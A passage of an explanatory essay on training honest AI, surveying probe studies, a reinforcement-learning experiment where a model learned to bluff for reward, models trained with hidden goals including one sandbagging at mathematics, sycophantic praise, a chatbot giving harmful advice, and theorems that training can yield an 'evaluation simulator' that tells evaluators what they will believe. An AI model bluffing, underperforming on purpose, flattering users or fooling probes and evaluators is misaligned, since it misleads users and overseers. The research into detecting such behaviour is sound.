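Villuri and colleagues found almost no sign of internal knowledge when models had to follow an ant's moves around a grid and check its final position. On long paths, the probe's AUROC was 58 per cent and that of the output scores was 54 per cent, where chance is 50. They also warn that probes can seem to detect a model's internal knowledge when they don't. When models wrote free-form answers, ten simple features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did.

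Wen and colleagues' result could mean that the model lacked the knowledge or that the detector looked for the wrong thing. Training can make a model stop reporting something it still represents. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) showed this with logic puzzles, in which a model with 3 billion parameters had to say whether a goal followed from a set of facts and rules. If the goal didn't follow, the model could say so and try to prove it, which earned a reward r if a checker accepted the proof. It could also bluff by claiming that the goal followed, which always earned a reward b.

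If a fraction p of the model's proofs succeed and each success earns r, honest attempts earn p × r on average. A bluff earns b, so bluffing earns more when b is greater than p × r. The model's proofs initially succeeded 77 per cent of the time on the simpler puzzles, so a successful proof had to earn at least about 1.3 times as much as a bluff for honest attempts to do better. This rule predicted the results well. No run that started above the threshold ended in habitual bluffing, while many that started below it did.

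Bottman and Oblomkov trained a probe before the reinforcement learning began, then applied it unchanged to ten models that had ended up bluffing. It still distinguished the two kinds of puzzle, with AUROCs of 92 to 99 per cent. But at its original cut-off, it misclassified 55 to 98 per cent of the goals that didn't follow, as the models themselves now did. Training had shifted the internal signal without erasing the distinction. A developer could correct the cut-off using puzzles with known answers, but nobody has a similar set for questions about what to value.

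Other detectors are designed to catch lies about a model's own aims. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes on eight models trained to have hidden goals. On five of them, the probes separated false denials of the model's own goal from honest denials of goals it didn't have, with AUROCs between 90.4 and 99.7 per cent. The worst result was 63 per cent, for a model trained to underperform at mathematics. The researchers found evidence that this model may not have believed it had the hidden goal when asked. When they put an example of its behaviour in the prompt, the AUROC rose to 93 per cent.

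These probes thus seem to detect statements that a model treats as false. They might miss harmful advice from a model like the therapy chatbot, which usually justified such advice in its private notes as good for the user. If those notes reflected how the chatbot represented the advice, it would be sincere but mistaken in answering yes to a user who asked, "Is this good for me?"

### Praise, taste and selective truths

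Whether a poem is good has no clear answer, and a chatbot may praise a weak one without treating the praise as false. It is better to ask whether the chatbot would have said the same if the user had claimed to dislike the poem, because people understand that question and it has a clear answer. Developers can find the answer without relying on the model's honesty, by changing the user's message and running the model again. The 2023 sycophancy study by Sharma and colleagues found biased praise this way. The same check works for moral opinions, by having the user argue for the opposite side.

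The check shows that something other than the poem affected the praise, but it doesn't show how much praise the poem deserved. It also wouldn't detect a model that overpraises everybody equally.

Rerunning a chatbot is a small version of the comparison between possible selves, and it avoids the difficulty about counterfactuals, but nobody can rerun a person. To learn whether a feed had changed her taste, a user would have to know what she would like now if she had seen something else. A recommender could predict this, but an honest prediction can be badly wrong, as the 2022 simulation of recommenders showed. Randomised experiments can show that a feed changes people on average, but not whether it changed a particular user. She could still ask how the mix of posts in her feed had changed over the year, which has a clear answer and would give her something to judge.

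Honest answers to narrow questions would expose selective truths only some of the time. Suppose an AI model advising a user says only true things but omits whatever would weaken its case. The user could ask whether it left out anything it expected to change her mind. If the model had predicted her reactions and chosen its words accordingly, an honest answer would reveal the omission. But training on approval can favour one-sided answers without the model ever predicting her reactions, and then it could honestly say no.

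### What training can guarantee

The confident verdicts in the table assume an AI that answers honestly. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that one broad class of training methods can't guarantee honesty. They represent the world as a network of variables that influence one another. Developers can observe some of these variables but not others, which are called *latent*. Rewards can depend only on what the developers observe. An answer is *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it gives the value the AI considers most likely.

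For simplicity, the analysis assumes that the AI and the developers divide the world into the same variables and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them, so its results apply to the kind of question that narrow elicitation covers. It also assumes that the AI is *robustly capable*, meaning that it chooses the best possible policy for its objective in every set of conditions considered. If such an AI has enough information to identify the right answer, its honest answers are also true. Rewarding true answers therefore seems a promising way to train honesty, but two theorems show that this method has limits.

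The first covers evaluators whose mistakes the AI can learn to predict. In that case, every robustly capable AI is dishonest, because it gives the answer that the evaluator will believe. Friedl and colleagues call such an AI an *evaluation simulator*. It generalises the SmartVault system that reports what a person would conclude from the video. Suppose an evaluator marks 10,000 answers and makes predictable mistakes on 100 of them. An honest AI that knows all the answers gets 9,900 marks, and an evaluation simulator gets all 10,000. Mistakes that nobody can predict don't give the simulator this advantage.

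The second covers evaluators who make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an engineer who labels programs as correct or incorrect. If all the labels in training are right, an AI that reports whether programs are correct and one that predicts the engineer's labels will get identical marks. Their answers will differ only later, on programs with faults too subtle for the engineer to see. A training method with no preference between robustly capable AIs could produce either, because exactly the same policies are best for both objectives in training.

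The paper's title suggests more than its theorems establish. The second theorem shows that such training may produce an evaluation simulator, but gives no probability. The first theorem has a stronger conclusion and a realistic premise, since the students' mistakes in the programming experiment were regular enough for a simple rule to imitate fairly well. But its conclusion applies to ideally capable systems, which real models are not. Real training methods may also favour some solutions over others that earn the same marks. Christiano and colleagues' research depends on finding a method that favours the honest solution.

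The theorems also do not rule out feedback that depends on more than behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using a model's internal activity. Training could teach the model to fool a probe that reads this activity. Fel and colleagues, cited by Bottman and Oblomkov, found that a probe stayed largely reliable when its score counted towards the reward, as long as training did not adjust the model directly through the probe.

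Developers could also try to remove the predictable mistakes. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising only answers that people confidently reject, using an AI critic to point out how people might be wrong, and rechecking the examples that most affect what the model learns. They think enough care might reduce the error rate to one in a billion. But they acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated AI might be able to make people doubt anything, leaving developers with few confident judgements to train on.
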